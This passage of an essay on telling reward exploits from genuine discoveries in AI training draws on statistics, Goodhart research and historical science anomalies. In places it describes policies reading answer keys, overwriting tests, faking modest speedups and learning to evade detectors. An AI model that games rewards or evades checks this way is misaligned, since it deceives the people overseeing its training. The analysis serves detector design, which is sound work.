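| Bell curve, standard deviation 0.3 | 2% | 36% | 99% | over 99% |
| Bell curve, standard deviation 0.6 | 3% | 6% | 22% | 73% |
| Student's t, scale 0.3 | 2% | 15% | 43% | 72% |

A speedup of 3 times is almost certainly legitimate under all three assumptions. At 30 times, a team with the costs above would reject the result under the first assumption and check it under the other two. The decision therefore depends on how often real improvements are that large.

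Past results may not show which distribution is right. Under the t distribution, about one legitimate speedup in 90 is greater than 30-fold, compared with one in 140,000 under the narrow bell curve. A team with 50 verified speedups would probably have seen none that large under either distribution. If the team's filter rejects every speedup above 30-fold, the team will never collect the evidence that could show that the filter is wrong.

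The model also assumes that no exploit produces a speedup above 1,000 times. Taken literally, this means that a speedup of 2,000 times must be legitimate. If the filter penalises only implausible speedups, a policy could also learn to fake a modest one, and a high score would then no longer be a sign of an exploit.

### Discounting a high score or disregarding it

Bayesian statisticians have also studied how the tails of a distribution affect the treatment of outliers. Philip Dawid in 1973 and Anthony O'Hagan in 1979 worked out when a Bayesian analysis will disregard a reading far from all the others. O'Hagan's paper, *On Outlier Rejection Phenomena in Bayes Inference*, distinguished outlier-resistant distributions such as the bell curve, under which an extreme reading keeps its influence, from outlier-prone ones such as Student's t, under which its influence can fade to nothing. *Simple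 proof of robustness for Bayesian heavy-tailed linear regression models* (2025) calls this line of research "resolution of conflict" and extends such results from simple averages to regression.

For example, suppose a solution's score is its true quality plus an independent error. If both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the best estimate of the quality is half the score, so a score of 3 implies a quality of 1.5 and a score of 10 implies 5. If the error instead follows a standard Cauchy distribution, which has very heavy tails, a score of 3 implies a quality of about 0.7 and a score of 10 implies only about 0.2, because a score that high is more likely to come from a huge error than from huge quality. If the quality has the Cauchy distribution and the error has the normal one, a score of 10 implies a quality of about 9.8.

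In this example, the same calculation halves the score, almost disregards it or leaves it almost unchanged, depending on which tail is heavier. It uses no separate rejection rule. A filter that always discounts extreme scores therefore relies on the assumption that errors have heavier tails than real improvements.

The highest of several scores tends to be too high, even when nobody is exploiting anything. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) considered three options, each worth 0, with unbiased estimates whose errors have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so someone who picks that option should expect to be disappointed by that amount. Muehlhauser (2011), in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, puts the disappointment at about two standard deviations for 30 options. For 16 rollouts of equal quality, it would be about 1.8 standard deviations.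 The disappointment is smaller when the options really differ, and this result still held after Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected an error in their simulations.

Their remedy is to combine each estimate with what was known beforehand. Suppose solutions average 5 with a standard deviation of 2. One solution scores 10 on a test whose error has a standard deviation of 4, and another scores 8 on a test whose error has a standard deviation of 1. If the solutions' true values and the test errors are normally distributed, the first estimate moves a fifth of the way from 5 to 10, which gives 6, and the second moves four fifths of the way from 5 to 8, which gives 7.4. The solution with the lower score is therefore the better choice. If both tests were equally accurate, the adjustment would pull both scores toward 5 but leave their order unchanged. The optimizer's curse is a reason to discount a high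 score and to repeat a poor measurement, but it doesn't by itself justify rejecting the highest-scoring result.

Some training methods build in a similar discount. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model trained on people's preferences supplies the score. It derives an adjusted reward of

μ − σ²/2β

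where μ is the average estimate of the reward, σ is its uncertainty and β is the strength of the KL penalty. If β is 1, a response with an estimate of 6 and an uncertainty of 2 gets 4, while one with 5 and 1 gets 4.5. The general formula also has an optimistic form, which adds the uncertainty term instead of subtracting it. Subtracting it protects against errors in the reward model, but it lowers the reward of any unfamiliar response that the model is unsure about, including a discovery.

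### When perfect agreement is a warning

A result can also be suspicious because the evidence for it is too consistent. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a Roman pot that is equally likely to come from Britain or Italy. A test is positive 70% of the time for ordinary British pots and 30% of the time for ordinary Italian ones. But 1% of pots from either place contain a contaminant that makes the test positive 90% of the time. One positive result raises the probability that the pot is British to 70%, and five in a row raise it to 95%. The probability then falls to 90% after ten and 62% after twenty, because an ordinary British pot would almost certainly have tested negative at least once by then.

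They applied the same calculation to witnesses who pick a suspect out of a police line-up. If 1% of line-ups are so biased that witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt from 50% to 95%. If only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses still provide less evidence of guilt than three.

A similar problem can arise in training when the answer key contains errors. Suppose 20% of the answers in a key are wrong, about the rate that Shao and colleagues reported for one mathematics dataset, and there is a 1% chance that the policy has found a way to read the key. A policy that solves every problem correctly would match the key on 20 out of 20 problems only about 1.2% of the time. A perfect match raises the probability that the policy read the key from 1% to 47%, and 40 matches out of 40 raise it to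 99%.

The warning applies only when honest work would normally show some failures. If the tests for a program are all sound, a correct program passes every one, and the team should expect a perfect score. The pot example also shows why repeating a test may not help. Once contamination is the likely explanation, further positive results give almost no evidence about where the pot came from, and an archaeologist needs a different test. A training team that suspects its test suite likewise needs an independent check, since rerunning the suite would repeat the flaw.

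### Selecting harder when errors have heavy tails

Training searches for high scores as well as evaluating them, so it matters what happens as the search gets stronger. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) wrote the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of a response and X is the error in its score. They named the paper after Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

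One of their two models of optimisation keeps only the responses whose score U is above some threshold. Suppose the true value V and the error X are independent. If X has a sufficiently heavier tail than V, the average true value of the kept responses falls back towards the average for all responses as the threshold rises, because selection increasingly favours lucky errors in the scoring. If X has a very light tail and V has no upper limit, the average true value of the kept responses grows without limit, so the highest scores are worth pursuing even though they contain errors.

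A KL penalty does not remove the problem. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, some policy has an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model, which is the distance the penalty measures. Such a policy makes extremely high rewards slightly more common. For example, suppose the reference model's reward exceeds x with probability 1/x³. A policy that gets a reward above 1,000 in 1% of its responses raises the average reward by about 15, with a KL divergence of 0.15. A policy that gets a reward above 1,000,000 in one response in 100,000 raises the average by the same amount, with a divergence of only 0.0003. If the rewards followed a bell curve with the same spread, raising the average by 15 would require a divergence of at least 150.

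*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the KL penalty a "last-resort hedge" because the penalty limits how far a policy can follow a faulty reward but does not correct the reward itself. The paper also notes that some large training runs now omit the penalty.

Bounded rewards, such as scores of 0 and 1, rule out the extreme case but don't prevent exploits from taking over. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits the reward into true acceptability and a spurious part, and points out that training multiplies each response's probability by an exponential function of its reward. Suppose a model gives good answers 50% of the time, bad ones 49% of the time and an exploit 1% of the time, with rewards of 1, 0 and 3. If the KL penalty has a strength of 0.5, the best policy under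 that reward gives the exploit 49% of the time and good answers only 45% of the time. This policy is worse than the original, even though the reward correctly ranks good answers above bad ones.

Capping the reward can also remove the incentive to make a discovery. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose profits are heavy-tailed. If its designers cap the reward, the agent has no incentive to pursue very large gains or avoid very large losses.

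It remains uncertain how often reward errors have heavy tails in practice. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed, which they took as a sign that the errors are light-tailed too. But other researchers had already found that training against small reward models eventually lowers true quality, which light-tailed, independent errors should not cause. To explain this, Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on true quality.

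They give a simple example of how much such dependence can matter. An option's true value follows a standard normal distribution. The error is zero for unusually good or bad options, but for middling ones, with true values between −1 and 1, it follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Yet a score above 6 comes from an exceptional option about once in a billion draws and from a middling option with a lucky error about once in 800, so an option with a very high score is almost certainly middling.

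El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguished a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation does not help the true goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption that the goal and the error are independent. They found that when both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error, selecting higher scores keeps improving the goal even if goal and error are correlated. In a second example, the error has a heavy tail and tends to be larger when the goal is smaller. With one choice of parameters, the goal averages 1 before selection and about 0.001 among cases that score above 30.

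Exploits in training resemble the second example more than the first, because they raise reward most on tasks that the policy cannot solve legitimately. This gives more reason to suspect extreme rewards on those tasks, though a discovery is also most valuable there.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the KL penalty with a Rényi penalty, which more heavily penalizes making a rare response much more common. Under a KL penalty of strength 1, 5 more points of reward multiply a response's relative probability by e⁵, or about 148. Under one version of the Rényi penalty, the probability grows only in proportion to how far the reward exceeds a threshold, so a response 10 points above the threshold gains twice as much as one 5 points above it. Like a method from robust statistics, the penalty limits the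 influence of an extreme reward without discarding it.

They tested this on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, after raising its rewards to powers as high as the tenth, which made the tails heavy but kept the rewards in the same order. With the KL penalty, quality as measured by a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed, while with the Rényi penalty it usually rose and then levelled off. Because they made the tails heavy on purpose, the experiment shows that the Rényi penalty helps when tails are heavy, but not how common heavy tails are.

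### Why false rejections stay hidden

To use any of these rules, a team has to estimate how often its detector makes each kind of error, and it gets far more information about one kind than the other. Helmbold, Littlestone and Long studied this problem in *Apple tasting* (2000). A learner sees a series of apples and decides whether to taste or discard each one. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one both count as mistakes, but the learner finds out whether an apple was good only if it tastes it. Raman, Subedi and colleagues give the example of a spam filter in *Apple Tasting* (2023), where users rarely look through the messages the filter removes.

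A learner that always follows its current rule can go on discarding the same kind of good apple forever. Helmbold, Littlestone and Long got round this by adding random tastings. Suppose that a learner with full feedback would make at most M₊ false acceptances and M₋ false rejections. Now let the learner taste each apple it would have discarded with probability q. It takes 1/q false rejections on average to discover each error of that kind, which adds M₋/q mistakes in all. Over T apples, the random tastings add at most qT more. The total is smallest when q is √(M₋/T), which gives the bound that Raman and colleagues report:

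expected mistakes ≤ M₊ + 2√(T × M₋)

With 10,000 apples and an M₋ of 4, the learner should taste 2% of the apples it would otherwise discard. It then makes at most 400 mistakes beyond M₊. If it tasted none of them, it could make thousands.

*Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2025) constructs a method that learns without randomness. But if a learner needs to learn about apples it has reason to doubt, it still has to taste some of them, whatever method it uses.

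Unlike tasting an apple, which reveals whether it is good, reinforcing a suspicious rollout does not reveal whether it is an exploit. Training makes the rollout more likely, and if the scoring is faulty, it rewards the rollout again. The team can find out only by checking the rollout in some other way. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback*, by Gangrade, Kag and colleagues, studies a problem closer to this one, in which the learner may decline to classify a case, for example to spend more resources on it, and gets feedback only when it declines.

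Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, described the same problem in people and organisations. They called it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, hot or cold. Suppose people try a new option whose results average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and drop it if their first result is negative. Half drop it and go on believing it is worth about −0.8 on average. The others continue and learn that it is worth 0. The average belief is therefore about −0.4, although everyone's first result was an unbiased measurement. Denrell and March found that this biases learning against risky and new options.

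In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell later extended the result to learners who try a disappointing option less often but don't drop it. A wrongly penalised discovery fits this case because the policy still produces it occasionally, though too rarely for the mistake to be easy to notice.

The same imbalance affects the people who maintain the filter. If the filter accepts an exploit, the exploit spreads, and somebody eventually notices that the policy's programs don't work. Rejecting a discovery leaves no visible damage, so if the team tightens the detector after each exploit it finds and never hears about the discoveries it loses, the detector will become too strict.

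### Checking some flagged rollouts at random

A random sample of the flagged rollouts can correct this. Suppose a filter flags 500 rollouts, and the team checks 50 of them at random and finds 10 legitimate ones. It can estimate that about 100 of the 500 (20%) were false rejections, with a plausible range of roughly 11% to 33%. The sample has to be random because if engineers choose the rollouts that look most promising, they'll find more discoveries but won't learn how often the filter is wrong.

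Checking the sample is worthwhile even when rejection looks like the best choice for every rollout. In the earlier example, a rollout with a 97% chance of being an exploit has an expected loss of 1.2 if rejected and 2 if checked. Each check therefore adds 0.8 to the immediate expected loss, and checking 50 of 1,000 such rollouts adds 40. If the true probability turns out to be 70%, the expected loss from each rejection was actually 12, so checking later rollouts of that kind instead of rejecting them saves 10 each. Those savings offset the 40 after four rollouts.

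Accepting flagged rollouts at random is harder to defend. At 97%, accepting a rollout loses 8.5 more on average than rejecting it, and without a separate test it reveals little. Random acceptance makes more sense where mistakes are easy to reverse, such as in a small copy of the training run that the team can inspect and discard. Denrell and March also warned that protecting against the rejection of good options makes people more likely to persist with bad ones.

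Random selection has a further advantage over a fixed rule when the policy is learning to avoid the detector, because the policy cannot learn which rollouts will be checked. If the team instead checks only programs above a certain length, training can favour exploits in short programs.

### Who sets the costs

This mathematics does not determine Le and Ld. Swapping their values in the example, so that the loss is 40 for reinforcing an exploit and 10 for losing a discovery, lowers the threshold for rejection from 0.8 to 0.2. Two teams could therefore agree on the probability that a rollout is an exploit and still treat it differently because they chose different losses.

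Philosophers of science call this problem inductive risk. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist must decide when the evidence is strong enough, and this depends on how serious a mistake would be. For example, he argued that accepting that a drug contains no lethal amount of a poison requires much stronger evidence than accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

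Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists could avoid the problem by reporting probabilities and leaving the decision to others. A training team can follow that advice in part. The detector can give a probability for each rollout, and the people responsible for the system's use can openly decide how much weight to give each kind of error, perhaps with different weights for a research experiment and a product. This is better than a single threshold that an engineer chose for convenience, because others can see and dispute the weights. The two errors may also harm different people. Accepting an exploit can leave users with software that only appears to work, while rejecting a real discovery loses the developer a competitive benefit, so a developer that considers only its own losses may accept too many exploits.

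Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's reply, arguing that settling on a probability is itself a decision to accept a claim and so raises the same problem. Heather Douglas developed a more practical objection in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). She discussed studies of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats, in which pathologists examining the same liver slides disagreed about which showed tumours. How pathologists classify a borderline slide affects whether the study overstates or understates the danger, and they classify it before anyone calculates a probability.

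A team that trains a detector makes similar choices. For example, it has to decide how to label programs that overwrite the tests but also solve the problem, which Wong and colleagues put in a separate category. If the team labels them as exploits, the detector will give higher exploit probabilities to unusual but working solutions than if the team labels them as legitimate. Setting the threshold separately does not undo that choice, so the people who decide how much each kind of error matters also need to know how the labellers handled borderline cases.

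## Anomalies in science that were set aside as errors

Wrong rejections usually go undetected, but because scientists keep records, a few in science have been discovered years later. In each case, someone had a measurement that did not fit expectations, a plausible idea of how it could be wrong, and only a few ways to check it.

### Neptune and Uranus

On the evenings of 8 and 10 May 1795, the French astronomer Michel Lalande measured the positions of a series of stars. One of these apparent stars was Neptune, which nobody recognised as a planet for another 51 years. Neptune had moved between the two evenings, so it and a neighbouring star crossed his telescope's view in the opposite order. In two marginal notes in the notebook, an unknown writer cross-referenced the two evenings' entries and attributed the mismatch to "a transposition of altitude" (quoted in Standish, 2002, *Early Observations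 and Modern Ephemerides*).

A recording mistake was a reasonable guess, since such mistakes were common and astronomers had found only one new planet in recorded history. But it would have been easy to check by observing on a third evening, when the object would have moved again. The writer may have added the notes later, when Lalande's uncle was assembling the observations for publication. Even then, anyone who checked the recorded position would have found no star there.

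Modern astronomers still cannot use the two measurements. Both differ from Neptune's calculated position by nearly 8 arcseconds in the same direction, about twice their uncertainty (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Standish suggests that Neptune may have looked slightly ghostly, which made Lalande hesitate, or that the two errors match by coincidence. A reading can therefore contain both a real discovery and a measurement error.

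The astronomer Alexis Bouvard deliberately rejected data on Uranus. After William Herschel discovered the planet in 1781, others searched old records and found 17 earlier observations, dating back to 1690, by people who had taken it for a star (Krajnović, 2016, *The contrivance of Neptune*). These were valuable because Uranus takes 84 years to orbit the Sun, so the observations since 1781 covered less than half an orbit when Bouvard published his tables of its motion in 1821. Bouvard allowed for the pull of Jupiter and Saturn but could not find an orbit that fitted both the old and the new positions. He decided that the old observers had been less precise and set their sightings aside.

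If the old sightings had been the only problem, Bouvard's tables should have kept matching new observations of Uranus. They soon stopped matching, and by the 1840s the gap was larger than ever. Bouvard himself came to suspect that an undiscovered planet was pulling on Uranus, according to the Linda Hall Library's *Alexis Bouvard* (2024).

Urbain Le Verrier recalculated the positions of Uranus from the original records of old sightings, with better corrections for the bending of light in the atmosphere and for the Earth's motion, and found them far more accurate than astronomers had believed. Whitmore (2026), in *The Historical Observations*, lists how far they lay from the orbit calculated without a new planet: +67 arcseconds in 1690, +110 in 1715, −5 in 1756 and −55 in 1769, with a low of −71 by 1771. Careless observation would be more likely to produce scatter than a steady drift across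 the records of three astronomers.

By 1845 Uranus's recent positions were also more than 120 arcseconds from those predicted, but Whitmore argues that a slightly altered ellipse could still have fitted them reasonably well. No single ellipse could fit both the older and the recent positions. Le Verrier calculated where an unseen planet would have to be, and on 23 September 1846 Johann Galle and Heinrich d'Arrest in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that position. James Challis, who had been searching from Cambridge since July, observed the planet three times without recognising it.

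Bouvard had a general reason to doubt the old observers, but he needed to know how large their errors could plausibly have been. Being less precise than modern observers did not mean they were wrong by 110 arcseconds. Le Verrier could reverse Bouvard's decision only because the original observations still existed.

### The ozone hole and a faulty check

According to a well-known story, NASA's satellite recorded the Antarctic ozone hole years before anyone announced it, but a computer program discarded the low readings as errors. Statisticians used the story to warn against automatic outlier rejection. Pukelsheim (1990), in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, tried to trace it and published a reply from Richard McPeters, the head of NASA's ozone processing team, who attributed the story to a colleague's mistaken answer in a television interview.

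According to McPeters, the program kept every reading and flagged any below 180 Dobson units as possibly wrong. (Dobson units measure the total ozone overhead, and 100 units would form a layer 1 millimetre thick at ground-level pressure.) It flagged low readings because some of its roughly 50 million measurements a year were certain to be bad, and nobody had reliably measured so little ozone before 1983. Bhartia and McPeters (2018) add a technical reason in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*. The program calculated total ozone using 21 standard profiles of the atmosphere, which ran from 200 to 650 units, and its results were unreliable far outside that range. A flag therefore meant that the program could not interpret a reading properly, which did not show that the reading was false.

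In July 1984 the team was processing the data for October 1983 and noticed a sudden increase in flags. They first suspected the ageing instrument but soon ruled that out. They then compared the readings with the only ground measurements they had, which came from the South Pole. The station there had a good record, and it reported normal values of about 300 units for the same period. However, its operators had used the wrong wavelengths, and the station later withdrew the measurements.

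Suppose the NASA team had thought the low readings equally likely to be real or false, and had expected the South Pole station to be right 95% of the time. A normal reading from the station would then have cut the probability that the low readings were real from 50% to 5%. A check that is usually right can therefore make a mistaken rejection harder to correct than if there had been no check, because people have good reason to stop looking.

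In October 1984 the South Pole station sent its new measurements directly to NASA, and these agreed with the satellite. By December the team had submitted a summary of the low readings to a conference planned for the following August. Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey published first, in May 1985, using measurements from their station at Halley Bay. By 1984 the spring ozone layer there was only about two thirds as thick as in earlier decades, according to UKRI's *Meet the scientist who discovered the hole in the ozone layer*.

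Data that could have checked the low readings existed, but the people who needed it did not have it. The Halley Bay figures were not in the shared archive. Shanklin wrote to NASA in October 1983 to ask whether satellite data could confirm values of about 200 units, but his letter went to a different NASA centre from the satellite team's, and the team was running about nine months behind. A Japanese scientist, Shigeru Chubachi, presented low readings from another Antarctic station at a conference in 1984. Martin Heimann recalled, in a comment on Gavin Schmidt's *What did NASA know?* (2017), that people there told Chubachi to check his calibration. Schmidt blames the delay more on poor communication between separate groups than on excessive trust in an algorithm.

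Farman was harsher, saying in a later interview that the program had flagged about 70% of the October data and "no-one was looking at it". NASA submitted the conference summary five months before his paper appeared, which counts against his claim that no one was looking. But his complaint applies to any filter whose operators do not watch the number of flags. A sudden rise in that number alerted the NASA team, and because the program had kept the flagged data, they could extend the standard profiles downwards and reprocess the readings.

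A training team can repeat NASA's mistake by trusting a check that seems independent. If an engineer tests a flagged program against a second set of answers and those answers are wrong, a correct program will fail twice, and the second failure will seem to confirm that the program is wrong.

### Radio bursts and microwave ovens

In 2007 astronomers reported a very short, bright burst of radio waves in old data from the Parkes telescope in Australia. Its lower frequencies had arrived slightly after its higher ones, as happens when radio waves pass through thin ionised gas in space, and the size of the delay suggested that the burst had come from far outside our galaxy. It became the first known fast radio burst.

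Four years later, other astronomers reported a group of signals from the same telescope, which they named perytons. These signals appeared across the telescope's whole field of view, as nearby interference does, and their delays clustered within about 10% of the 2007 burst's delay. The burst therefore came under suspicion too. *Fast Radio Bursts* (2018), a review, lists lightning-like discharges, meteors and passing aircraft among the explanations considered for perytons.

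Perytons resembled the disputed burst, so the shape of the signal could not show whether the two had the same kind of source. *Identifying the source of perytons at the Parkes radio telescope* (Petroff, Keane and colleagues, 2015) describes a search for what produced the perytons. The 25 already reported had all occurred during office hours and mostly on weekdays. In December 2014 the observatory installed a receiver that monitored local interference over a wide range of frequencies. Three perytons appeared in one week of January 2015, and each coincided with a burst of emission at 2.3 to 2.5 gigahertz, the range that microwave ovens use. A telescope in India was observing the same patch of sky during one of the three and detected nothing.

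The astronomers then tried to make a peryton. They heated mugs of water in the site's microwave ovens and let the ovens run to the end of the cycle. The first session produced one peryton, which may have come from an oven that someone else was using, and the second produced none. On 17 March they opened the oven doors while the ovens were still running. The staff kitchen's oven produced three bright perytons, exactly when its door was opened. Opening the door mid-cycle worked about half the time. If the astronomers had stopped after the second session, they might have wrongly ruled out the ovens, because they had not yet tested what happens when someone opens the door early.

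Knowing the source also let them rule out the ovens as the cause of the 2007 burst. Its delay matched that of the perytons from the staff kitchen, but the telescope had been pointing almost due south, where its own dish blocked the line from that oven to the receiver. The visitors' centre had a clear line, but its oven produces a different delay, and the burst arrived at 5:50 a.m., when the centre was closed. The burst also appeared strongly in only three of the telescope's 13 beams, as a source in one part of the sky would.

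Rejecting every signal with a delay near 400 units would have removed both the perytons and the discovery. Astronomers at Parkes already had a better rule, which was to discard signals that appeared in all the beams at once. That rule is based on how interference reaches the telescope, not on how surprising the signal is.

### Davis's missing neutrinos

Nuclear reactions in the Sun produce vast numbers of neutrinos, tiny particles that almost never interact with anything. To count some of them, Raymond Davis used a tank of 378,000 litres of cleaning fluid nearly 1.5 kilometres down in the Homestake gold mine in South Dakota. Occasionally a neutrino turned a chlorine atom in the fluid into radioactive argon. Every two or three months Davis flushed out the argon with helium and counted the atoms as they decayed.

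Davis's first measurements of neutrinos from the Sun, published in 1968, gave a rate of no more than 3 solar neutrino units, while John Bahcall's model of the Sun predicted about 7.5. After nearly 30 years of work on both the experiment and the model, the measured rate was 2.56 and the predicted rate was 7.6. Davis (2003) recalled in *Nobel Lecture* that he thought the solar model was probably wrong, while many physicists thought his experiment was wrong. According to *Solar neutrinos* (2025), the most common explanation for a decade or more was an error in the solar model.

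Some of the argon might have stayed in the tank, so Davis tested for this in several ways. In one test, colleagues put 500 atoms of radioactive argon into the tank without telling him the number, and he recovered them. He also made argon inside the tank with a neutron source and found the expected amount. None of his tests revealed a fault that could explain the shortage. Bahcall and others found no serious fault in the solar model either, and measurements of vibrations in the Sun later supported the model's temperatures.

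Vladimir Gribov and Bruno Pontecorvo had proposed the right answer in 1969, a year after the first results. Neutrinos come in three types, but the Sun makes only electron neutrinos, and Davis's tank could detect only those. If some changed type on the way, he would miss them. Davis recalled that most physicists found this idea elegant but unlikely. Everyone who blamed the experiment or the solar model had assumed that neutrinos keep their type, and no further test of the tank could have exposed that assumption.

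Few people worked on the problem for the next two decades, and Davis's was the only solar neutrino experiment to produce data in that time, according to *The Evolution of Neutrino Astronomy*. A Japanese experiment, Kamiokande, confirmed the shortage 23 years after he first saw it. The Sudbury Neutrino Observatory in Canada then used heavy water to detect the other types as well, and its results showed that Davis's measurement and Bahcall's prediction had both been right. About two thirds of the most energetic solar neutrinos had changed type, and the total agreed very well with the solar model, according to Physics Today's *Novel heavy water detector unveils the missing solar neutrinos*.

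Doubt was reasonable here, and it did little damage because Davis kept measuring. Dropping the experiment in 1970 because its result was implausible would have removed the best evidence that something was wrong with the theory of neutrinos. Resolving the anomaly took so long because there was no second experiment that worked differently.

### Neutrinos that seemed to outrun light

Scientists were right to be suspicious in 2011, when another neutrino experiment produced an even stranger result. The OPERA detector, under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, detected more than 15,000 neutrinos sent from the CERN laboratory about 730 kilometres away. According to the CERN Courier, they seemed to arrive 60.7 nanoseconds earlier than light would have. The two stated uncertainties, 6.9 and 7.4 nanoseconds, combine to about 10, so the result was six standard deviations from the speed of light. Random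 error alone would produce such a gap about once in a billion attempts.

There was strong evidence against OPERA's finding that neutrinos travelled faster than light. In 1987, neutrinos from an exploding star about 168,000 light-years away reached the Earth within hours of its light. With the speed advantage that OPERA measured, they would have arrived about four years before the light. The comparison was not conclusive, because these neutrinos had far lower energies than CERN's, but a theory that allowed both results would have had to be odd.

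The OPERA team searched for a fault for many months before publishing the result in September 2011. CERN's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos* (2011) describes how they presented it as an unexplained anomaly and asked others to examine it. In November they repeated the measurement with pulses only three nanoseconds long, which removed one possible error in matching neutrinos to the protons that had produced them. The neutrinos still seemed to arrive early, but the repeat relied on the same timing equipment in Italy.

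A later version of *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector in the CNGS beam* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) reports a fault in the timing equipment. When the team remeasured the delay along an 8.3-kilometre optical fibre in December, it was about 73 nanoseconds longer than in 2006 and 2007. A badly connected cable had let less light through, so the electronics responded late and the neutrinos appeared to arrive early. The detector's main clock also ran fast by about one part in eight million, which had a smaller effect in the opposite direction. After both corrections, the neutrinos arrived 6.5 nanoseconds early, with uncertainties of about 7 and 8 nanoseconds, so their speed was consistent with that of light.

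Cosmic rays provided independent evidence of when the fault began. Some of the particles they produce pass through OPERA and then through another detector, LVD, 160 metres away. The difference between the two detectors' recorded times jumped in August 2008 and jumped back in December 2011, when technicians reconnected the cable. All the data behind the claim were collected between those dates.

ICARUS, another Gran Sasso experiment with its own timing system, reported in March 2012 that the seven neutrinos it measured had not travelled faster than light. Those seven were better evidence than OPERA's 15,000, which were all timed through the same faulty connection. By June, four experiments at Gran Sasso had measured neutrino speeds consistent with the speed of light.

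An older set of data deserved rejection for the opposite reason, that its figures agreed too well. In 1811 Abram Robertson, at the Radcliffe Observatory in Oxford, timed stars as they crossed five wires in his telescope. With evenly spaced wires, the first and fifth times should add up to about the same as the second and fourth, and to about twice the third. For a month from 7 January, Robertson's figures matched exactly every time. Yet his timings of the same star on different nights varied by well over half a second, so real readings could not have matched so perfectly. Standish concluded that Robertson had made up at least some of the figures, but considers the observations without this pattern legitimate.

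Standish also judges the parts of a drawing by Galileo separately. Galileo made the drawing in January 1613 while charting Jupiter's moons, and unknowingly included Neptune. It shows the planet on a straight line with Jupiter and a known star, as modern calculations predict, but at the wrong distance from the star. The researchers who found the drawing suggested that the modern orbit of Neptune might be wrong. Standish thinks it more likely that Galileo, who had little interest in background stars, did not draw the distance to scale, and would use only the alignment, if anything. A training team could similarly keep a useful algorithm from a rollout but refuse to reward the program that contained it if the program tampered with its tests.

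### How often scientists reject good data

Cases like Neptune and the ozone hole can make rejecting anomalies look much more dangerous than it is. If scientists set aside 1,000 odd readings, of which 990 are errors and 10 are discoveries, and later work uncovers five of the discoveries, historians will write about those five. Few people will describe the 990 errors, such as loose cables and misread dials. A reader who knows only the famous cases will conclude that rejecting an anomaly is always a mistake, although 99% of these rejections were correct.

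The historical record also omits the other five discoveries in the example. Historians know about Lalande's mistake only because other people found Neptune and could calculate where it had been in 1795. Famous cases therefore show that false rejections happen and how they come about, but not how often they happen.

The psychologist Kevin Dunbar avoided part of this bias by recording ordinary laboratory work as it happened. According to Times Higher Education, more than half the experiments that scientists discussed in his recordings gave unexpected results. In some laboratories, over 75% of the data was unexpected, according to the Foresight Institute's *Learning from science*. Scientists usually repeated the experiment and generally got the odd result again. Even then, they might not follow it up, because they had too much unexpected data to pursue all of it. Some threw away a month's work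 because it made no sense.

These figures measure how common surprises are, but not how many of the discarded results were real. A result that survives repetition may still be an error. OPERA repeated its measurement in November 2011 and got the same result, which was later found to be an error.

The closest thing to a measured rate of false rejection comes from weather records. *Comprehensive Automated Quality Assurance of Daily Surface Observations* (Durre, Menne and colleagues, 2010) describes automatic tests for a worldwide archive of daily temperatures, rain and snow. Because researchers use the archive to study extremes, the tests had to catch errors without removing real heatwaves and storms. People reviewed random samples of the flagged values, and the team used these reviews to set each test's threshold.

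The system flagged 3.6 million of more than 1.5 billion values, or 0.24%. Durre and colleagues give a false-positive rate of 1% to 2%, which must be the share of flagged values that were valid, or between 36,000 and 72,000 good readings. They define the rate as the fraction of valid values that the tests identify as errors, but 1% of all valid values would be about 15 million, far more than the system flagged.

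That is a low rate, and the method behind it is sound. Durre and colleagues (2008) had explained why a common shortcut, planting known errors in the data and counting how many the tests catch, would not have worked. The flagged values would be a mixture of planted errors, real errors and good readings, so the count would be of little use for estimating false rejections. They also recommended checking whether flags cluster in certain places, periods or kinds of weather.

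The false rejection rate could be low overall but much higher among unusual values, as with a detector tested mainly on routine solutions. If 200,000 of the archive's values were real extremes, and all the false rejections were among them, the system would have removed between 18% and 36% of those extremes. The reviewers could also have been wrong about readings unlike any they had seen. In 1983, a reviewer with access to the South Pole figures would probably have agreed with the flags on the satellite's low ozone readings.

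The rate also depends on how well people understand the subject. A reviewer can compare a doubtful temperature with those at nearby stations, and knows roughly how hot or cold a place can get. Nobody had similar checks for the first fast radio burst, and a training team may have none for a strategy that no one has used. The 1% to 2% is therefore better read as what careful tuning can achieve on familiar data than as an estimate for discoveries.

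## Surprising AI results that proved to be exploits or discoveries

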